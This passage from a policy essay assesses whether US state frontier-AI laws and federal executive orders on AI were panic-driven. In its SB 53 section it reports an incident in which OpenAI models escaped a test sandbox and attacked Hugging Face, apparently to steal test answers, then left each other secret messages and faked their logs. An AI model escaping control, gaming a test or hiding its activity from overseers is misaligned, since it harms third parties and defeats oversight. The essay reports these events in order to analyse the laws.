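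SB 1047 therefore shows the evidence mark only in part. Legislators acted without evidence of the harm itself, and some of their numbers were close to guesses. But they answered objections, amended the bill in response, and gave regulators a way to update the thresholds.

### Who called it panic?

The clearest accusation came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the group as saying the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about "machines run amok" and other nightmares with "no basis in reality". The committee replied that this contradicted what leading researchers and the heads of AI companies were saying in public.

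That reply is only partly convincing, because even a famous scientist's forecast is uncertain. But Chamber of Progress had made a very strong claim, and leading developers' concern about the danger was good reason to doubt it. Hinton said in support of the bill that the risks were "very real", although nobody, including him, would have predicted forty years earlier how far AI would progress. Bengio called the bill a practical way to test powerful systems and apply suitable safety measures.

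The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had warned of a moral panic about AI, was more careful in its letter to Wiener. It praised his intentions and argued mainly about costs and legal details. Wiener had accused the firm of fearmongering, which it denied. But it made forecasts of its own, warning that the bill would drive companies out of California, hurt startups and help China catch up. According to LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, Wiener replied that similar predictions about California's 2018 laws on data privacy and net neutrality had not come true.

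Some of the firm's points were good. It objected that company officers would have to describe uncertain future risks under penalty of perjury, and legislators removed that penalty less than two weeks later. It also noticed that the fine-tuning rule had no minimum cost, and legislators added one of $10 million. However, the firm confused two thresholds in its letter. It said that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models had used that much computation in their original training, for which the threshold was 10²⁶.

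Supporters also sometimes used alarming language. LAist reports that Ari Kagan, co-founder of the AI company Momentum, told lawmakers in July that the bill was needed to prevent a disaster like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island. The Assembly privacy committee opened its analysis with a letter in which current and former AI company employees mentioned human extinction. But the same analysis contains pages of careful work on definitions, and legislators weakened the bill's enforcement after Kagan's warning.

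Both sides had interests to protect. Andreessen Horowitz said it had more than $35 billion in committed capital and managed funds invested in nearly 100 AI development firms. The trade groups opposing the bill represented companies that might have to obey it or that built products on the models it covered. Anthropic would also have had to obey it, but Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would help the largest developers by discouraging new competitors. That is a reason to be wary when a large developer calls the burden manageable, although the $100 million threshold exempted most small competitors.

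The bill's sponsors were campaign groups, but some of its supporters could have benefited from more demand for safety research and testing. Wiener had consulted the Alignment Research Center on the 2023 outline. METR, which the Center for AI Safety quoted in support of the bill, was formerly called ARC Evals. Legislators were hearing evidence from a fairly small group of people, though these connections don't make METR's warning wrong.

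### Newsom's objections

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and said that safety protocols must be adopted. He did not say that legislators had panicked or hurried.

His main objection was that the bill selected models by computation and cost rather than by actual risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might become just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". This is a fair criticism of the text, because even if regulators had lowered the computation threshold in 2027, they could not have changed the $100 million minimum, and a cheap but dangerous model would have been exempt from the testing rules.

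The fault resulted partly from compromise. The similar-performance clause could have caught some models that matched the largest ones with less computation, but it would have helped little with specialised models because it was based on general performance. To meet Newsom's objection in full, legislators would have had to cover many more developers, which the business groups that opposed the bill would have liked even less. Legislators could instead have looked for a direct test of dangerous abilities, but somebody would still have had to decide which models to test.

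Newsom's second objection was weaker. He complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating systems by how they are used makes sense for the harms that the EU's high-risk rules address, such as unfair decisions about jobs and loans, but less sense for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a model would be dangerous even if most customers used it to write emails, and its developer would mainly have to test the model itself rather than every use.

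He also wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their abilities. This was his best point about the evidence, since legislators had shown that models were improving but not when they would become dangerous. But he did not explain how much analysis would be enough, or why the bill's yearly review of the computation thresholds could not have used it.

According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be true, as they can of the EU AI Act, but a legislator who fixed one fault could easily make the other worse.

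### Caution or lobbying?

Newsom's veto message is poor evidence that California's institutions stopped a panicked bill. He did resist a measure that Wiener's office said had overwhelming public support, unlike the governor who signed Megan's Law, and he asked for better evidence. But legislators had already removed the worst drafting faults before the bill reached him, and he didn't accuse them of exaggerating the danger.

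The other reading is that lobbyists defeated a carefully considered bill. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reports staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Newsom's argument about smaller models closely resembles one CalChamber made in April, and CalChamber thanked him for the veto. Early in his veto message, Newsom also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

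But a similar argument is weak evidence of influence, because people can reach an obvious criticism independently. The opponents also included members of Congress, and the companies did not all agree. Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. This counts only a little in his favour, because a governor can sign many small bills and still give way on the one that worries the biggest companies.

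Newsom's later actions are stronger evidence that he was not acting only to please the industry, since he could have let the subject drop after the veto. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that he convened an expert group on frontier models. California then enacted a narrower law, SB 53, the year after the veto. Industry pressure probably made the veto more likely, and it clearly affected the August amendments, but Newsom also had a reasonable objection to the bill's design.

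The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate had passed the bill by more than that, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short.

Before the veto, legislators spent months correcting mistakes in SB 1047 and cutting back enforcement. That record is better evidence against panic than the veto itself, because opposition from a powerful industry can defeat a careful bill as well as a hasty, badly drafted one. Critics can still argue that legislators acted too early, but acting too early is different from acting in a panic. Studies of panic-driven laws usually start from statutes that passed, so they rarely include failed bills like this one. This can make alarm look more powerful than it is, because the studies miss cases in which a legislature or governor resisted it.

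## What changed in the state laws that followed SB 1047?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier-model law since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The three laws share most of their design, requiring the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. None of them shows much sign of panic. A stronger criticism is that they are symbolic, which gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a test and a California official said that the state's law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

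### The report Newsom asked for

In September 2024, the month of the veto, Newsom asked three people to advise California on regulating AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their working group published a draft report on 18 March 2025, invited comments and finished the report on 17 June.

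The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), names 24 people who reviewed the draft. They include Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of AI catastrophe. One chapter summarises the criticism the group received and what it changed in response.

Newsom had picked at least one adviser who shared his dislike of the vetoed bill, SB 1047, but the report went against his main objection to it. The report described thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and gave computation as an example.

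The authors admitted that scientists did not yet have rigorous ways to test AI models, so they counted forecasts, simulations, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. A careless legislator could use this broad definition to justify almost anything. The authors partly made up for this by recommending laws that would produce better evidence, so that later legislators would have less need to rely on forecasts.

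Their historical cases came from the internet, consumer products and energy. They took the internet as a reason to think about AI safety early, because its early designers made choices that were hard to reverse later. Logan used the same path dependence to explain why bad registration laws survive, so it is also a reason to be careful with early laws. From consumer products and energy, they concluded that governments should use companies' expertise but have someone independent check the companies' safety claims.

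The report did not endorse any bill, but Wiener used it to write a new one. The table compares the report's main recommendations with the law that California passed.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish their safety practices and testing | Adopted, but developers choose their own standards |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted for employees who work on the gravest risks, but not for contractors |
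| Have outsiders evaluate models, and protect the evaluators from legal action | Left out, though developers must explain how they use outside evaluators |
| Collect reports of harm | Adopted for the most serious incidents only |
| Disclose how developers obtain their data | Left out |
| Keep thresholds up to date | Partly adopted: a state department recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them |

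### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing centre. Wiener proposed adding transparency rules in July, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Senate had already passed the earlier version by 37 votes to 0, so its vote is weak evidence of support for the new rules. Newsom signed the final bill on 29 September.

The law applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the same number as in SB 1047. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, whereas SB 1047 used a threshold based on the cost of training. A well-funded startup could therefore train a very powerful model and avoid most of the duties because its revenue was still low.

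A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can get elsewhere, and it doesn't count losses in share value.

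Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, and manages the risks of using them inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for these measures, but the developer must follow its framework and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with every new model. Smaller developers above the computation threshold only have to publish basic facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

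Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Employees who assess or manage these risks can report dangers or violations without retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to complain internally. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

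Legislators narrowed SB 53 before they passed it. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists thirteen changes they made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

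Critics say that lobbying weakened the law, and this list largely supports them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California had traded away safety and liability provisions. Some of the thirteen changes were reasonable, such as excluding information that is already public. But legislators also removed the audits, even though the expert report had called outside evaluation a key way to make companies more open. A panicking legislature would be unlikely to concede so much to its opponents.

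### New York rewrites its law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, just before California's experts finished their report. Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member, wrote the bill. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

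Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. New York's governors often bargain this way, and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year. The amendments replaced most of the Act's text with text from California's law. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the two laws as having "substantially identical text".

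| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of dangerous models | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
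| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Hochul sought these changes, and parts of the technology industry had opposed the bill. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Meta worked against the bill through several groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, so it had reason to highlight Meta's lobbying. Hochul could also defend the changes as practical, because a developer that operates in both states can now use much the same documents in each. The Act's sponsors still kept some provisions that California's law lacks, including the 72-hour deadline and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

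Legislators voted for one text in June, and Governor Hochul then negotiated a very different one in private. This made the process less open, but it was not hasty. She took six months to sign the Act, and the text she preferred had already been through California's legislature.

### Illinois and the spread of one law

Illinois came next when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports. The accountancy firm KPMG (2026) describes the act as based on the California and New York laws. It goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year.

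| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | The same | The same revenue line |
| Publish safety plans and risk assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes, usually within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

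Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed only three states with such a law in October.

Unlike the sex offender registration laws, the AI laws spread without any threat to states' federal funding, and the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier models. States copied California because its text was available and had already held up in debate with the industry. The resulting similarity between the laws is convenient for developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) that all three laws also let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards.

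A state that copies another state's law also copies any mistakes in it. Agreement among three states is weaker evidence than it looks if two of them relied on the first one's research. Legislators can copy statutes much as people copy beliefs in Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascades.

### Speed and evidence

The California and New York laws do not show the speed that marks panic-driven lawmaking. No event triggered either law, and Wiener had been arguing publicly for the main ideas since 2023. SB 53 was hurried at the end, however. The final text is dated 5 September 2025, the Assembly committee held its hearing on 11 September, and the legislature passed the bill two days later. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. But the late changes mostly reduced what developers had to do, and the committee did examine them.

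Pritzker signed the Illinois law fifteen days before OpenAI announced the break-in, so Illinois legislators were not reacting to it either. They also started from a text that two other states had already debated.

California does even better on evidence. Its experts published a draft, took criticism and revised it, and legislators then used their recommendations on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reports. I would score this mark of panic as absent there, although some of the bill's numbers look like guesses. Between July and September, the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 to more than 50, while the revenue threshold rose fivefold. The mark is partly present in New York, because Hochul agreed to adopt California's rules before they had taken effect, when nobody could know how well they worked. Illinois had at most six months of California's experience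 to draw on, but it did not simply accept California's decision to drop audits.

### Are the laws symbolic?

SB 53 requires little beyond what the largest developers said they were already doing. Brookings, a think tank, notes that much of the law turns companies' existing practices into rules. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law provides only "disclosure of intent", whereas controlling catastrophic risk would require proof that the safety measures work. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether developers comply and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

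The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, defends this approach. It calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Trust but Verify*. They say that legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that forces companies to reveal what they know should make the next law better. The paper is partly a defence of its authors' own work, as Singer and co-author Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 report. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which is subject to the law.

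Turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty is useful because companies do abandon promises. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if they crossed certain red lines. SB 53 still allows a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the change and explain why it was made.

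California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, so it now has almost a year of results. New York's does not take effect until January 2027. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026. Both companies also kept separate voluntary policies, which they can change more freely.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law, claiming that OpenAI had broken it when releasing a new model. OpenAI denied the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, sharply criticized how little the law requires, saying that a company can "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it (Fortune, 2026). The attorney general's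 office would not say whether it was investigating. A violation may be difficult to prove because it is legally unclear what would count as one, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The hack in July was a much harder test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The models escaped their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents, programs that pursue a goal without supervision, joined the attack. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

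On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

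The official's answer is open to dispute. Later that month, outside investigators reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not necessarily to test whether models would deceive their own developer, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth category applied. If officials and lawyers can disagree about whether such a striking event needs a report, developers will find it easy to decide that smaller ones do not.

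The state says SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reading of the law, since the hack killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. But it is a poor defence of the law's design, because the experts wanted incident reports to learn about dangers, and California learned of this incident, one of the most informative so far, only because the companies chose to disclose it.

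New York's law has the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) confirms that the final RAISE Act adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had also counted some events that only showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. That version might well have covered the hack. Wiener says the same of SB 1047, but he was running for Congress when he said it and had reason to defend his bill.

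California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly under older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 appears well suited to such allegations, but the complaint's title page does not cite it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after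 the Hugging Face hack*).

The charge of symbolism is therefore partly right. SB 53 has made developers publish commitments, and it protects employees who report violations. But its incident rule missed the event that most needed to be reported, and the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The public cannot check this by counting reports, because the state keeps them confidential and does not have to publish its first summary until January 2027. The California and New York laws partly show the breadth and fit mark because they do too little. Illinois's audits should help with compliance, but auditors can only check whether developers follow the rules, even if those rules are weak.

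### California reconsiders

Newsom has since revived several ideas from the bill he vetoed. In September 2026, amid alarm about AI systems escaping their developers' control, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, including a way to shut down dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state set safety standards for developers, require independent testing and order an emergency shutdown. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, which *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as AI designing its own successor without human input.

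Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has called for a stronger SB 53.

It is too early to judge SB 53 by how it is later revised. The new proposals look more like panic-driven lawmaking than the original law did, because they followed a trigger event, the hack, which OpenAI announced 120 days before Newsom published them. But legislators had already examined outside audits and shutdown powers at length in 2024, and the hack gave them evidence that SB 53 was too narrow. The proposed limits on recursive self-improvement have had much less scrutiny. Officials would first have to decide what counts as an AI designing its successor, given that developers already use AI for much of their research.

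Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incident reports it has received, and another department must recommend whether to change which developers the law covers. Both documents are due by 1 January 2027, so legislators should be able to consult them before voting on a new bill.

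## Do the US executive orders on AI fit the pattern?

Most of the US executive orders on AI show some haste or rest on thin evidence, and President Trump's orders against regulation rest on weaker evidence than the orders meant to make AI safer. President Biden's order of October 2023 took months to prepare but gave no reason for its compute threshold. Trump's orders of January and December 2025 responded to a fear that the United States would lose a technological race, but offered little evidence that the rules they targeted were slowing American companies. His order of June 2026 followed a real advance in AI models' ability to find security flaws in software. Compliance is voluntary, though, and much of how the order works is secret.

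| Order | Speed of drafting | Evidentiary basis | Breadth and fit | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden, October 2023: reporting duty for large models | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present | No score: revoked after an election |
| Biden, October 2023: everything else | Absent | Partly present | Absent | No score: revoked after an election |
| Trump, January 2025: revocation and replacement | Partly present | Present | Partly present | Partly present |
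| Trump, December 2025: state AI laws | Partly present | Present | Partly present | Too early to score |
| Trump, June 2026: government access to new models | Partly present | Partly present | Partly present | Too early to score |
| Trump, September 2026: a new name for AI | Present | Present | Does not apply | Too early to score |

### Judging an order without hearings or votes

A president can sign an executive order without hearings, amendments or a vote, so there are no committee stages to skip. The formalities listed in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* do not test whether a policy will work. Each order has a number, cites the president's legal authority and appears in the Federal Register, and the White House budget office analyses its effect on the budget.

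Presidents use executive orders partly because they are quick, so speed matters less than it does for a statute. It matters more whom officials consulted before the signing and whether outsiders saw a draft. Some consultation can also come afterwards, because an order is mostly a list of instructions, and agencies normally have to invite public comments before they turn an instruction into a binding regulation. This later consultation should count a little in an order's favour if the comments could still change something important.

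Later revision is the hardest mark to judge. Legislators who want to change a statute have to win a vote and usually explain what is wrong with the law. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order on the first day, without a vote and for any reason. A revocation is therefore evidence of a flaw only if the new administration identified one.

### How Biden's order was written

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 334 days after the release of ChatGPT. According to the law firm Mintz (2023), the White House had announced on 21 July, 101 days before the signing, that an order was coming.

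The best account of the drafting, Boak and O'Brien's (2023) Associated Press report *Biden signing new AI order*, describes months of meetings, including two with Biden's science advisory council and two with his Cabinet. Biden also questioned technology executives and campaigners, and told one group in San Francisco in June to take as long as they needed. Good Morning America reports that former president Barack Obama spoke to company leaders, academics and campaigners to inform the administration's approach. On 26 October, Biden reviewed the order with his aides in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

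The same account contains the best evidence of alarm. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled Biden saying, "We can't move at a normal government pace." Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake pictures of himself and his dog and learning that software could copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the film gave Biden plenty more to worry about.

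The film cannot have started the work, because it reached cinemas in July and Biden was already holding meetings in June. The fake pictures and voices mattered more. Boak and O'Brien report that these fakes led Biden to prioritise labelling AI-generated material. This evidence came from a few striking examples, much like some of what Kenneth Baker told MPs about pit bulls, although anyone could check that the voice-copying software worked.

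Other parts of the order had a longer history. The White House had published principles for protecting people from unfair automated decisions in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. At the signing, Kamala Harris, then vice president, said that she and Biden had begun convening people before generative AI captured the world's attention (*Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023). There was also evidence of actual harm, since facial recognition had worked less well for some racial groups and contributed to mistaken arrests.

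The order covered many subjects, but that does not necessarily make it overbroad. The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mentions fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weak competition and national security. Editors at AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, tagged the order, formally titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with nine kinds of risk and 22 governance strategies. But most of the order told federal agencies to write guidance or study a problem, with deadlines of 90 to 365 days, so the immediate work fell on officials rather than on harmless companies or users.

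### The reporting duty

The main exception was a reporting duty on developers of the largest models. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about its training plans, its protections against theft of the model, and its safety test results. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

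The order gave no evidence that danger begins at either number, and the separate biological threshold suggests that the drafters knew computation alone was a poor measure of danger. They also treated both numbers as temporary, telling the Commerce Department to replace them with better technical conditions and update those regularly.

A strict scorer could mark the evidence for this duty "present", as it is for the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. Biden's version is easier to defend because the Commerce Department could change the thresholds without reopening a political deal, and companies only had to report information. If officials do not know which models are dangerous, they can find out without much burden by asking the few largest developers for their test results. A badly chosen threshold would have given those companies some paperwork or let a dangerous model go unreported.

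### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. It was one of dozens of Biden's orders that he cancelled that day. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July, and technology groups had threatened to challenge the order, according to the news site NOTUS.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement. Its stated policy, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, was to maintain America's lead in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

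The reporting duty ended before the Commerce Department finished a permanent regulation for it, but much of the administrative structure survived. The department's AI Safety Institute, which tested new models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Federal agencies kept their chief AI officers and special precautions for the riskiest uses of AI.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also survived in California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it. Biden's officials had meant it to be temporary, but state legislators made it much harder to change by writing it into law.

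### Fear of losing a race

*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a page on the White House's website, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Trump's November 2025 order on using AI for scientific discovery has similar language. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he has also signed orders to promote AI in education and childhood cancer research, and in July 2025 he barred the government from using models with ideological biases.

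Fear of losing a race can leave the same marks on a policy as fear of AI, because Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade does not depend on what people are afraid of. Defeat by a foreign rival is easy to picture, and an official who doubts that it is likely may worry about looking naive or disloyal. Either fear can produce careless policy without being exaggerated. China is a serious competitor, for example, but that does not show that a particular American rule was helping it catch up.

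In the January 2025 order, Trump called existing AI policies barriers to innovation but offered little evidence, naming no model, product or company that they had held back. Officials received more than 10,000 public comments on the action plan, but only after Trump had revoked Biden's order, whereas Biden's meetings took place before he issued it.

Someone who opposes regulation could reply that a government needs good evidence to impose a rule but not to remove one. That principle is reasonable for rules that burden many people, but it is less persuasive for a duty that applied to very few companies and was meant to collect evidence, because abolishing it also left officials knowing less. The repeal only partly shows the mark of speed, because new presidents often sign orders in their first week and Trump had publicly promised the repeal.

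### The order against state laws

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 tried to curb state AI laws through federal agencies after Congress had refused to do so by statute. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried and failed to add a ban to the annual defence bill. A draft executive order leaked in November.

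The signed version set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Congress used a similar threat in the 1990s to make states adopt sex offender registries. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would override state AI laws, except on some subjects, such as child safety.

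The order was not especially hasty, since people had been arguing about the idea for seven months. Its exception for child safety also answered one of the main objections to the ban that the Senate rejected. But the long debate is weaker evidence of care because almost every senator voted against the proposal and the president then pursued it without them.

Trump's main argument was that companies, especially small ones, would struggle with fifty different sets of rules. This is a normal concern in a large market. The European Commission had the same worry about national laws in 2021, but it compared several options and estimated what each would cost. Trump's order contained no estimate. It singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Neither that law nor California's SB 53 had taken effect, so nobody could have measured any harm to developers.

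State laws on frontier models were also becoming more similar. That same month, New York agreed to replace most of its new law with California's text. The worry is more reasonable for subjects such as hiring software and chatbots, where states have quite different rules.

Critics of SB 1047 objected that it regulated on the basis of forecasts. The December order also relied on forecasts, in its case about the effects of regulation. SB 1047 scores better on evidence because legislators answered objections in public and repeatedly rewrote the bill, while the order's drafters never had to explain it to a committee. The order therefore scores "present" on this mark, though a good cost estimate would have changed the score.

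The order could not repeal any state law, because only Congress or the courts can override one. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against the Colorado law, and members of both parties have drafted a bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Illinois passed its frontier-model law in 2026 despite the order. The order partly shows the breadth and fit mark, because its threat to broadband money could hurt residents who have nothing to do with AI.

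### Mythos and the change of policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as banks and large technology firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks, as O'Brien (2026) recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The Mythos announcement is the closest thing to a trigger event behind any of the orders, although it demonstrated what a model could do and was not an attack.

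Some of the work may have started earlier. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said officials had been preparing a security framework before Mythos set off a "new cybersecurity panic". But that framework was about testing AI systems that governments used, so it is only weak evidence that officials had already thought about reviewing every powerful new model.

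On 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that developers should release new models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Congress had created such a rule for medicines in 1938. The much milder draft order asked developers to volunteer access to their models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners, and ruled out compulsory licences.

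Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives in the room. He cancelled after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

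Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to revive the order. Executives at several large AI companies helped by telling the White House that it could not put off a decision forever. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump approved a version with a 30-day window on the evening of 1 June, aides drafted the final language the next morning, and he signed it that day.

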